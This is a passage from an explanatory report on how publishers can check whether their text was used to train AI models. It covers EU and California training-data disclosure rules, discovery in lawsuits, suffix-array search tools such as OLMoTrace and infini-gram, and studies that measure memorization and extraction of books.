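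The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in. The form covers every stage of training but not documents that a model retrieves at run time. If a chatbot fetches the *Courier*'s page to answer a question, the developer doesn't have to mention that page.

How much a developer has to disclose depends on where the data came from:

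- For the total amount of text, it ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- It must name a public dataset only if the dataset makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of that type (text, for instance) in the training corpus.
- For content licensed from publishers, it says only whether it has such deals and for what type of content. It names private datasets from other suppliers only if they are already publicly known.
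- For pages it crawled itself, it gives the crawler's name, the dates, a description of the sites, and a list of the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- It says whether it trained on user data, and names any AI models on the market that generated training text for it.

Under these thresholds, a developer that used 20 trillion tokens of public text could leave a dataset of 600 billion tokens unnamed, which is about 600 million articles of 1,000 tokens each. The size boxes also reveal little about current models. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion weights, falls in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

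The domain list is the most useful item for a publisher. Even a local newspaper might appear on it, since it has thousands of articles and many websites contribute only a page or two. But whether it appears depends on how the developer counts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear how to measure size and whether the 10 percent applies to each type of content or to everything together. If a developer added up bytes across all content, video sites could push most newspapers off the list.

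A bigger gap is that the list covers only websites the developer crawled itself. Many developers get web pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly publishes large snapshots of the web. These snapshots count as a public dataset, so the developer gives the dataset's name and a link and does not have to list the websites in it.

The Commission decided that developers need not disclose individual works, because the law calls for a "summary" and the Commission had to protect trade secrets. For domains missing from the list, it recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a site and trained on it. That would answer most of the *Courier* editor's question, but developers don't have to follow the recommendation.

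### One summary and what the editor would need

The EU requires a summary of a model's training content by the day the model goes on the market. GPT-5.5 went on the EU market on April 23, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, four days before the EU could start enforcing the rule. The table compares some of the summary's answers with what the *Courier*'s editor would have to know.

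| Item on the form | OpenAI's answer | What the editor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets, with links | Common Crawl, with no link or dates | Which snapshots, so that she could check them for her pages |
| Top 10 percent of crawled domains | Five kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals" | Whether her newspaper's domain is on the list |
| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, from about 2018 to December 2025 | When it fetched her pages, and whether she had blocked it by then |
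| Licensed content, yes or no | "Other", a box that is not on the Commission's form | Whether an aggregator had passed on her articles under a license |
| Models that generated training text | GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Whether those models had trained on her article |

The crawler dates are odd because OpenAI made GPTBot's name public in August 2023, so for the first five years of that period no publisher could have excluded GPTBot by name. The missing Common Crawl dates also matter, because Common Crawl has a public index of the pages in each snapshot. If the editor knew which snapshots OpenAI had used, she could find out in minutes whether the article was in one of them. If it was, she would know that OpenAI had a copy, though OpenAI might then have filtered it out.

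OpenAI is not unusual in this. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission tells rights holders that they will receive a list of the top 10 percent of scraped domains. But *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports that as of August 7 no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most had named Common Crawl without saying which version. Some, including the French company Mistral, had not even named their crawler, and publishers need that name to block it.

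*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a method for grading these summaries using 242 questions, with more weight on the important ones, and applies it to five early examples. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored highest. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, though it was unclear whether Microsoft meant it as the official summary. Its answer to a question about training on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

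In its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab reports finding 80 summaries and considers 46 models to be missing one. Apertus has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-5.5 has a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a C and a D+. But the grades mostly measure how well a developer filled in the form. The image company Bria AI got an A for usefulness in the early study partly because it trains only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little. Someone trying to find out whether a particular picture was in that data would learn almost nothing from the summary.

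### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and require changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Office can also restrict access to the EU market, and that developers can be fined just for refusing an information request. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

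According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed them that week in an interview with a Brussels news site. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. She did not name them. Some makers of the most advanced models also received questions about security. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

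The AI Office can see more than the public can. Under a separate part of Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation, including where their training data came from and how they selected it, and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office must keep this documentation confidential. The Commission's notice also rules out "work-by-work" checks of whether a developer trained on specific content. The AI Office could force OpenAI to replace its five kinds of site with a list of domains, which would help the *Courier*'s editor a good deal, but it would not check whether OpenAI trained on her article.

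### California's summaries and a bill for lists of works

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have offered the public since January 2022. The summary must cover twelve categories, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. None of the categories is equivalent to the EU's list of domains.

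Developers have kept their disclosures short. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's as a list of broad sources: public internet data, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from human labelers and users. Copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. Orr argues that even a full list of contents would not be enough, because people also need to know why a developer chose the data before they can contest the choice. That is reasonable for questions about bias, but the editor would be satisfied with a full list.

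Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, to have the law declared unconstitutional (Goodwin, 2026). It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by making it give away trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. A federal court refused in March to block enforcement, and xAI's appeal was still under way in late October. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) warn that a win for xAI would give companies a model for attacking every other state law on AI transparency. They filed a brief against xAI, so they are not neutral, but the constitutional argument would indeed apply well beyond training data. The trade-secret argument is harder to accept while a few general sentences like OpenAI's are accepted as compliance, but it would be stronger if a court read the twelve categories strictly.

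Another California bill, AB 412, goes much further. Its 2025 version would require developers to document the works registered with the US Copyright Office that they knew they had used for training, and would let copyright owners ask whether their own works were among them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued that nobody could comply. Copyright arises automatically and registration is optional, so a web page rarely shows whether its text is registered. The Copyright Office's catalog lists titles and owners but does not contain the works themselves, so a developer has nothing to compare its data with. The EFF also expected the cost to fall hardest on small developers. Supporters replied that creators cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work, and that only the developers have that information. In July 2025, when the bill was in the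 state Senate, lawmakers postponed it until 2026.

The EFF is right about a complete list, but answering one owner's request is much easier because the owner can supply the text and the developer only has to search for it. A law limited to such requests would avoid most of the objection, although the developer would still need a searchable copy of its training corpus and a rule for how close a match has to be.

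### Searching the data during a lawsuit

In a US lawsuit, each side can make the other produce relevant evidence before trial, and a judge settles disputes about what must be produced. This process, called discovery, has given outsiders their most direct view of commercial training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and OpenAI later gave lawyers for the Times and other newspapers two virtual machines where they could search its training datasets for the newspapers' articles.

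The search was slow and easily disrupted. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on it since the start of that month. They also wrote that OpenAI engineers had erased their search data from one of the machines on November 14. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not use it to show where the copied articles had been used to build OpenAI's models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI disputed the lawyers' account and blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

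A search like this can show whether an article was included, how often it occurs, and in which dataset. But a plaintiff has to reach discovery in a lawsuit and pay lawyers and experts for weeks of work. Confidentiality orders usually keep the details from everyone else. The *Courier* could hardly afford this on its own, and its editor could not learn about her article from another newspaper's findings.

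### Presuming that a developer used a work

Some lawmakers would shift the burden of proof instead. Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, a court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if something about the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. It would then be up to the developer to prove otherwise. In a 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for a similar presumption against developers that do not meet their transparency duties. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the EU law that would put it into effect. The French bill needs the approval of the National Assembly as well as the Senate.

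The argument for a presumption is that the editor has to prove what is in a corpus that she cannot see but the developer can search. As long as she has the burden of proof, the developer benefits from keeping poor records and disclosing little. A presumption would give it a reason to keep good records.

Opponents object that a developer would have to prove that the article was never in the corpus. It would have to search the data from every stage of training, including old datasets it may have deleted, and then persuade the court that nothing is missing. Even an honest developer might fail, though one with signed records from before training would be in a much better position. The cost would again be easier for a large company to bear.

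Much depends on what counts as a sign of use, which the French wording leaves to the judge. A presumption based on mere resemblance would apply to many developers that had never used the article. A long word-for-word passage or a visit from the company's crawler in the newspaper's server logs would be a fairer basis. A developer that fails to disprove use has not necessarily broken the law, since the training may have been legal.

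### Publishing the whole corpus

A few developers avoid the problem by releasing everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the weights, code and checkpoints of its OLMo models, along with the training data for every stage. Anyone can search the data for a particular article. Whitmer and Rashkovich point out that the public learned of abuse images in a widely used dataset only because outsiders could inspect it.

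Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose less about their training data, as Orr notes, and any potential plaintiff can search a published corpus for their own work. Sharing the data also means distributing copies of other people's texts, which can itself create legal problems. Companies that compete on the quality of their data have a further reason to keep it secret. Most fully open models therefore come from nonprofits, universities and public projects, and they are less capable than the leading commercial models.

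A search of OLMo's training data can give the *Courier*'s editor a useful clue about OpenAI's, because OLMo's developer and OpenAI both used text from Common Crawl. If her article is in OLMo's corpus and came from Common Crawl, OpenAI could have obtained it there too, but the search cannot show what OpenAI trained on.

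## Searching the training data for an output's words and facts

Anyone who has the whole training corpus can search it for the words of an output. Reading trillions of tokens for every question would take too long, so the search needs an index. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has built one into OLMoTrace, a public tool for its OLMo models. A user asks an OLMo model a question on Ai2's website and clicks a button. A few seconds later, the tool highlights phrases in the answer that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them.

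OLMoTrace searches the data from every stage of a model's training (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). For OLMo 2 32B, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, a search took 4.46 seconds. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the tool also works with the newer Olmo 3 models, whose main pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. In July 2026, Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* still described it as a tool for Ai2's own models. The method would work for any other model if whoever runs the search has the full training data.

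### How a suffix array works

The index comes from infini-gram, a search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) present in *Infini-gram*. It relies on a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given point in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting points of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose the whole corpus is the sentence "the pump broke and the board hid the fault". It has nine words, so it has nine suffixes.

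| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the board hid the fault |
| 2 | 6 | board hid the fault |
| 3 | 3 | broke and the board hid the fault |
| 4 | 9 | fault |
| 5 | 7 | hid the fault |
| 6 | 2 | pump broke and the board hid the fault |
| 7 | 5 | the board hid the fault |
| 8 | 8 | the fault |
| 9 | 1 | the pump broke and the board hid the fault |

The computer stores only the text and the middle column (4, 6, 3, 9, 7, 2, 5, 8, 1), because it can read each suffix off the text. In a sorted list, all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. "The" begins rows 7 to 9, so it occurs three times. To find those rows, the computer looks at the middle row, checks whether the phrase comes before or after it alphabetically, and repeats this with the remaining half. Doubling the corpus adds one step, so about 42 steps are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens.

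The real index sorts tokens by their code numbers instead of words by their letters. It takes seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2, and stays on fast disks because no ordinary machine has that much memory. Ai2 splits it into 12 parts. Looking up the text that starts at one token of an answer takes about 40 steps in each part, with two disk reads per step, for a total of 960 reads. The disks can perform 80,000 reads per second, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about 1.2 seconds.

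*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a more compact version that searches more slowly. It stores the text and its index together in compressed form, at 44 percent of the size of the original text. Counting a phrase of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, but a passage of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. Its online version lets anyone search 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. If the *Courier*'s article was on the web by then, its editor could look up a sentence from it in seconds.

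### From an answer to a list of documents

An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 spans (unbroken runs of tokens), far too many to look up one by one. So OLMoTrace searches the sorted list once for each starting point in the answer and finds the longest match that begins there.

Suppose a model trained on the sentence above writes "the board hid the pump". The tool looks up the whole output, which is not in the list but would fall between row 7 ("the board hid the fault") and row 8 ("the fault"). Because the list is sorted, one of these two suffixes must share the longest beginning with the output. Row 7 shares its first four words, "the board hid the".

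The tool runs the same search from every later word of the output in parallel. The searches for "board hid the pump" and "hid the pump" find only shorter matches inside "the board hid the", so the tool drops them. The search for "the pump" matches row 9 and reaches one word further, so the tool keeps that match. "The board hid the" and "the pump" are called maximal spans because neither lies inside a longer match. The tool also rejects spans that run past the end of a sentence or line, or that begin or end in the middle of a word.

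Most maximal spans in a real answer are dull, so the tool keeps one for every twenty tokens of the answer, or 23 for an answer of average length. It chooses those with the lowest value of

p(span) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

where p(t) is the share of the training data that consists of token t. Five common words that each make up a fiftieth of the corpus get a value of about 3 in a billion. Two rare words that each occur once in a million get one in a trillion, so the tool prefers the shorter phrase. When Liu, Blanton and colleagues switched to this measure from simply keeping the longest spans, the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant rose from 57 to 64 percent. The formula ignores how often words occur together, though. "Hocus pocus" looks highly distinctive to it, even though anyone who writes the first word is likely to write the second.

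For each span it keeps, the tool fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives more weight to rare words. The query is the user's question together with the model's whole answer.

The tool also merges overlapping spans into a single highlight. If it kept both spans from the example, it would highlight all of "the board hid the pump", which is false and appears nowhere in the corpus. Ai2's guide to the tool, Liu's *Going beyond open data* (2025), warns that a highlighted phrase may not occur in any single document. Clicking a highlight shows which document contains which part.

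The developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (exactly what the user was asking about). The top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. More than a third of the top documents scored below 2, so they were off the topic or only broadly related to it. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave slightly higher ratings than GPT-4o did. The ratings measure whether a document is about the right subject, so a document can score 3 without having contributed anything to the answer.

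### What a match shows

A match proves that the words are in the training corpus, but not that the model learned them from the document the tool displays, because the tool compares strings and doesn't measure how a document affected the weights. Liu, Blanton and colleagues write that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as citations for it. Ai2 claimed too much in its announcement of Olmo 3 when it promised that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

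Many matches occur by chance. Liu, Min and colleagues searched a collection of 360 billion tokens for passages from human-written texts, after removing documents that overlapped too much with those texts. At a typical point in a text, the six tokens before it still appeared as a sequence somewhere in the collection. OLMo 2's corpus is about 13 times as large, so chance matches there should be longer.

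The programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), he reports that the model wrongly called him a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a different man. None of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with Willison, so they did not show where the false claims came from.

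Widely copied text causes a different problem. If the *Courier*'s sentence about the pump appears in the original article and in all forty rewrites, the tool shows ten of the forty-one documents at random. The original has about a one in four chance of being listed, and being listed would not indicate how important it was.

Even rare phrases match more often than one might expect. Ai2 describes a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and his colleagues, who looked for expressions that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a web collection indexed with infini-gram. Such expressions covered 41.6 percent of the text in top-selling self-published novels in which a detector found substantial AI-written text, and 37.2 percent in similar bestsellers in which it found none. Chakrabarty says one can conclude "with some confidence" that such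 an expression came from books. The high rate in the second group makes this hard to accept for any single phrase, although the difference between the two groups is informative.

A match is most useful when the phrase is odd or wrong. One OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Liu reports that OLMoTrace found the false date in the post-training examples, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for its larger model. The model is unlikely to have produced the same wrong date by chance, and examples of an assistant stating its own cutoff are an obvious source. Only retraining the model without those examples would confirm the cause.

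### When the facts match but the words do not

A chatbot that learned about the waterworks from the *Courier* may tell the story entirely in its own words. Searching the training data for the chatbot's sentences would then find only stock phrases. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested whether other methods could find the source of a fact in such cases.

The researchers needed facts with a known source, so they had language models write FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They continued the pretraining of nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion weights each, on these articles and on rewritten versions of them. They then asked each model questions that had not been part of the training and had short answers, such as a name or a date. For every answer, each method ranked the documents by how likely they were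 to be the source, and it succeeded if the source article or one of its faithful rewrites was in the top ten.

The collection also contained decoys, which the researchers call anti-documents. A decoy keeps the article's subject, style and much of its wording, but omits or alters the facts needed for the answer. For an article about an invented bridge that opened in 1911, the decoy might describe the same bridge but leave out the date. A method that matches only on topic would rank the decoy as highly as the real source.

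The researchers compared three approaches:

- *Text retrieval* mostly uses embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It ranks documents by how close they are to the answer, or to the question and answer together. The study included eleven variants.
- *SteerFuse* adds evidence from inside the model. It feeds each document to the model, averages the resulting internal activity, and checks whether this points toward the words of the answer. It then combines the result with a text-retrieval score.
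- *ScoringModel* is a small neural network trained on answers whose sources are known. It takes the target model's internal activity, text embeddings or both as input, and learned from 80 percent of the articles. The researchers tested it on the rest.

ScoringModel learns by minimizing

loss = −log [ exp s(r, D⁺) / ( exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D) ) ]

where s(r, D) is its score for answer r and document D, D⁺ is the true source, and the sum runs over wrong documents, including decoys. The loss is close to zero only when the true source scores well above all the wrong ones, so the network cannot succeed by recognizing the topic alone.

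The table shows the percentage of cases in which each approach placed a true source in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The researchers also disguised the questions in four ways to make the wording of the questions and answers less helpful.

| Question | Best text retrieval | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
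| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel's lead is larger than it looks, because the text-retrieval column shows the best of the eleven variants for each model and type of question. An auditor would have to pick a variant without knowing the right answers. SteerFuse needs no training, but most of the benefit of combining its two scores came from the text-retrieval score. The evidence from inside the model helped mainly when the researchers had swapped the key words, and even then SteerFuse did worse than the best text retrieval.

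None of the eleven variants searches for exact phrases the way infini-gram does. The closest is MinHash, which compares the overall wording of two texts. It found almost nothing, which is unsurprising when one text is a short answer and the other is a whole article. Searching for a rare name from the answer might have worked much better.

An auditor would probably get worse results than these. OLMo 2's training data has hundreds of thousands of times as many documents as FakeWiki, so it has many more that could be mistaken for the source. ScoringModel also has to be trained on answers whose sources are known, and these hardly exist outside an experiment like this. Each invented fact had only one original article, whereas forty-one texts report the broken pump. Li and colleagues call a high rank evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim".

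### Choosing what counts as a match

There is no standard for how long a match must be when searching a corpus. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that OpenAI used 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for test questions, while Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3. Researchers who try to get models to reproduce training text require longer matches, usually at least 50 tokens, according to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) in *How much more extraction risk do we find*.

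Willison's biography shows why the shorter limits are risky for tracing an output. One of its irrelevant matches, "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the", is 52 characters long, which is long enough to count as a match under OpenAI's threshold. A limit of 50 tokens would exclude nearly all such accidental matches, but it would also miss a single striking sentence that a model had borrowed.

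Xu and colleagues take every 50-character passage that starts at a word and calculate what share of them occur in the corpus, rather than relying on a single match. They treat a text as clean if the share is below 20 percent and as "dirty" if it is 80 percent or more. For a short answer with one borrowed phrase, counting the documents that contain the phrase is a better check. If only three contain it, they are worth examining as possible sources, but thirty thousand matches suggest a stock expression. Running the same search on comparable text that cannot have come from the corpus, such as articles written after data collection ended, also helps show how long chance matches usually are.

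If nothing matches, a shorter or looser search may still work. Infini-gram can look for documents that contain several phrases, so the *Courier*'s editor could search for "chlorine pump" together with "eleven days", and then with "11 days". She should search the corpus directly rather than rely on OLMoTrace, which may have found her phrase and dropped it as too common. She could then try text retrieval, which always returns the closest documents, even when the real source is missing.

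An exact search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the text was absent. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the passages, though an exact search of the new data would have found none of them. Many remained in the data as near-duplicates or shorter pieces, and others followed a pattern that a model can work out, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share completed fell to about 1 percent.

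A developer could also deliberately prevent the search from finding a match. In the same study, the researchers fine-tuned models on text that shared no sequence longer than a chosen length with a target passage, and the models still learned to complete the passage. One method trained them on many overlapping fragments of the passage, each just too short for a search to detect.

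## Showing that a model can reproduce a text

If the *Courier*'s editor has no access to the training corpus, her best evidence is the model's own output. Suppose she gives the model the first two sentences of her article, and it produces the next hundred words exactly as the reporter wrote them. The simplest explanation is that the model memorized the passage, so the result would support both memorization and inclusion.

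She would first have to rule out four other explanations. The wording may be so predictable that any good model would have written it. The prompt may have revealed the words. The chatbot may have fetched the article from the web. Or the model may have learned the passage from another page that quotes it.

### Ruling out the other explanations

The length of the matching text is the main protection against mistaking a chance match for memorization. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90 percent, which is very high for ordinary prose, it will write 50 correct tokens in a row about once in 200 tries, and 100 in a row about once in 38,000. Tests therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, which *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) equates to about 37 words.

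To measure how often matches occur by chance, researchers run the same test on text the model cannot have seen. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the corpus and 5,000 from entries dated after data collection ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued with the true text. It got the next ten tokens exactly right for 7.5 percent of the training passages and about 1.8 percent of the new ones, so predictability alone could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. When it had to reproduce the next 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74 percent of the training passages and on one new passage, which turned out to contain text from the corpus.

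The same comparison can show when a prompt gives the answer away. When the researchers asked a chat version of the model to repeat a passage word for word, it succeeded with 70.1 percent of training passages and 70.6 percent of new ones, so success was no evidence of memorization. The problem is less obvious in a published method that uses a computer to search for a string of tokens that makes the model output a given sentence. The method counts the sentence as memorized if the string is shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed criterion, it counted a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky as memorized by Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023. It also counted a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which the model could not have seen in training. The string that produced Brunson's remark contained several of its words, including "worst" and "possible scenario".

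The comparison texts should resemble the text in question as closely as possible. The editor could use 99 articles that the same reporter wrote after the model's training ended. For each article, including the disputed one, she would measure how probable the model makes the true continuation, and then compute

p-value = (1 + number of comparison articles that score at least as high) / (number of comparison articles + 1)

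If the disputed article scores above all 99 comparison articles, the result is 1/100, meaning that a comparable article the model had never seen would score this high at most once in a hundred times. A stricter standard of one in a thousand would take 999 comparison articles. Testing many disputed articles would still produce some false alarms.

Retrieval is easier to exclude. The editor can download the weights if they are public, or turn off web search if the service allows it. She can also ask the chatbot for an article that the *Courier* published last week. If it reproduces the article, it must be fetching text, because the article is newer than the model.

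The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model saw the text quoted elsewhere, and for most texts the editor can only show that some copy was in the corpus. The retraining study by Liu and colleagues showed that near-duplicates and fragments of a text can be enough for a model to complete it. In one of their tests, even a model with half a billion weights completed a short text word for word after fine-tuning on copies in which half the tokens were random.

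*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* objects that such experiments count a text as unseen even when the training data contained near-duplicates of it. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as being in the corpus. The editor wants to know whether the company used her reporter's wording, so near-duplicates should count, and a long reproduction is good evidence that it did. To show that the text came from the *Courier*'s own website, she would need the model to reproduce a passage that appeared nowhere else.

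### The probability of the true continuation

The traditional test uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The model then gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, and the researcher records a match or a failure. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a text may appear in some answers and not in others.

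Probabilistic extraction measures how often a model reproduces a passage when prompted with the start of it. The researcher splits the passage into a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens, that the model should produce. The probability p that the model produces exactly this suffix is found by exponentiating the suffix's log-probability given the prefix. With open weights, the researcher can compute p by running the model once over the passage, without generating any text.

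*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given a prefix from the novel, Llama 1 13B writes the true continuation with a probability of 14.3 percent. The greedy test misses it because a slightly different version has a probability of 14.8 percent. A third version, also almost identical to the novel, has a probability of 6.7 percent. If small differences don't matter, the model reproduces the passage in at least 36 percent of tries. Counting near-exact matches also adds many passages that an exact test misses altogether. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, it raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

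An outsider who cannot compute p has to keep asking. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of seeing the text at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the chatbot has a 1 percent chance of continuing the *Courier*'s article correctly on each try. If the editor tries ten times, she has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a correct continuation. For a 95 percent chance, the number of tries n must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so she needs 299 tries. If the chance on each try is 0.1 percent, she needs 2,995.

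### Two hundred books and fourteen models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whole books. It covers 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random, and the other half included popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta, which makes the Llama models.

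For each book and each of 14 open-weight models, they took the first 100 tokens and computed the probability that the model, given the first 50, would produce the next 50 (the suffix). They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping 100-token windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

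Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows coverage at a stricter 1 percent threshold for two novels, J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The developers of all three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
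| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, so an average across many books is a poor guide to how much a model has memorized of any one. Models of similar size also differed widely. At the 0.1 percent threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, but 4 to 6 percent for similarly sized models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of a book than older ones of the same size.

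The researchers checked their method on four books from 2025, which were too new to be in Llama's training data. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. They also ran the test on Microsoft's Phi-4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, using Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model reproduced only passages that Coates quotes from widely copied sources, such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A publisher who tested only those pages would have wrongly concluded that Microsoft had used the book.

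Each test supplies 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not mean that anyone can extract the whole book at once. The researchers therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, using a search procedure that favors the most probable text. They had to insert the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page novel, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers chose this novel because the model had memorized it so thoroughly, and they call it an extreme case.

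The 0.1 percent threshold is very cautious. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* instead compared each book with a newer one by the same author. For *The Hunger Games*, it used the 2025 prequel, after removing quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that the model already knew. The highest probabilities for passages in the newer books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. A passage in an older book counted as memorized if its probability exceeded the highest in the newer book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*.

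That is a very loose use of the word "memorized." If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, the model needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95 percent chance of producing it. At a thousand tries per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3 percent of the novel could be extracted within 100,000 tries. Passages that meet the lower threshold are good evidence that the book affected the weights, but the 12.3 percent figure is more relevant to whether copies will appear in a chatbot's answers.

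### Four commercial chatbots

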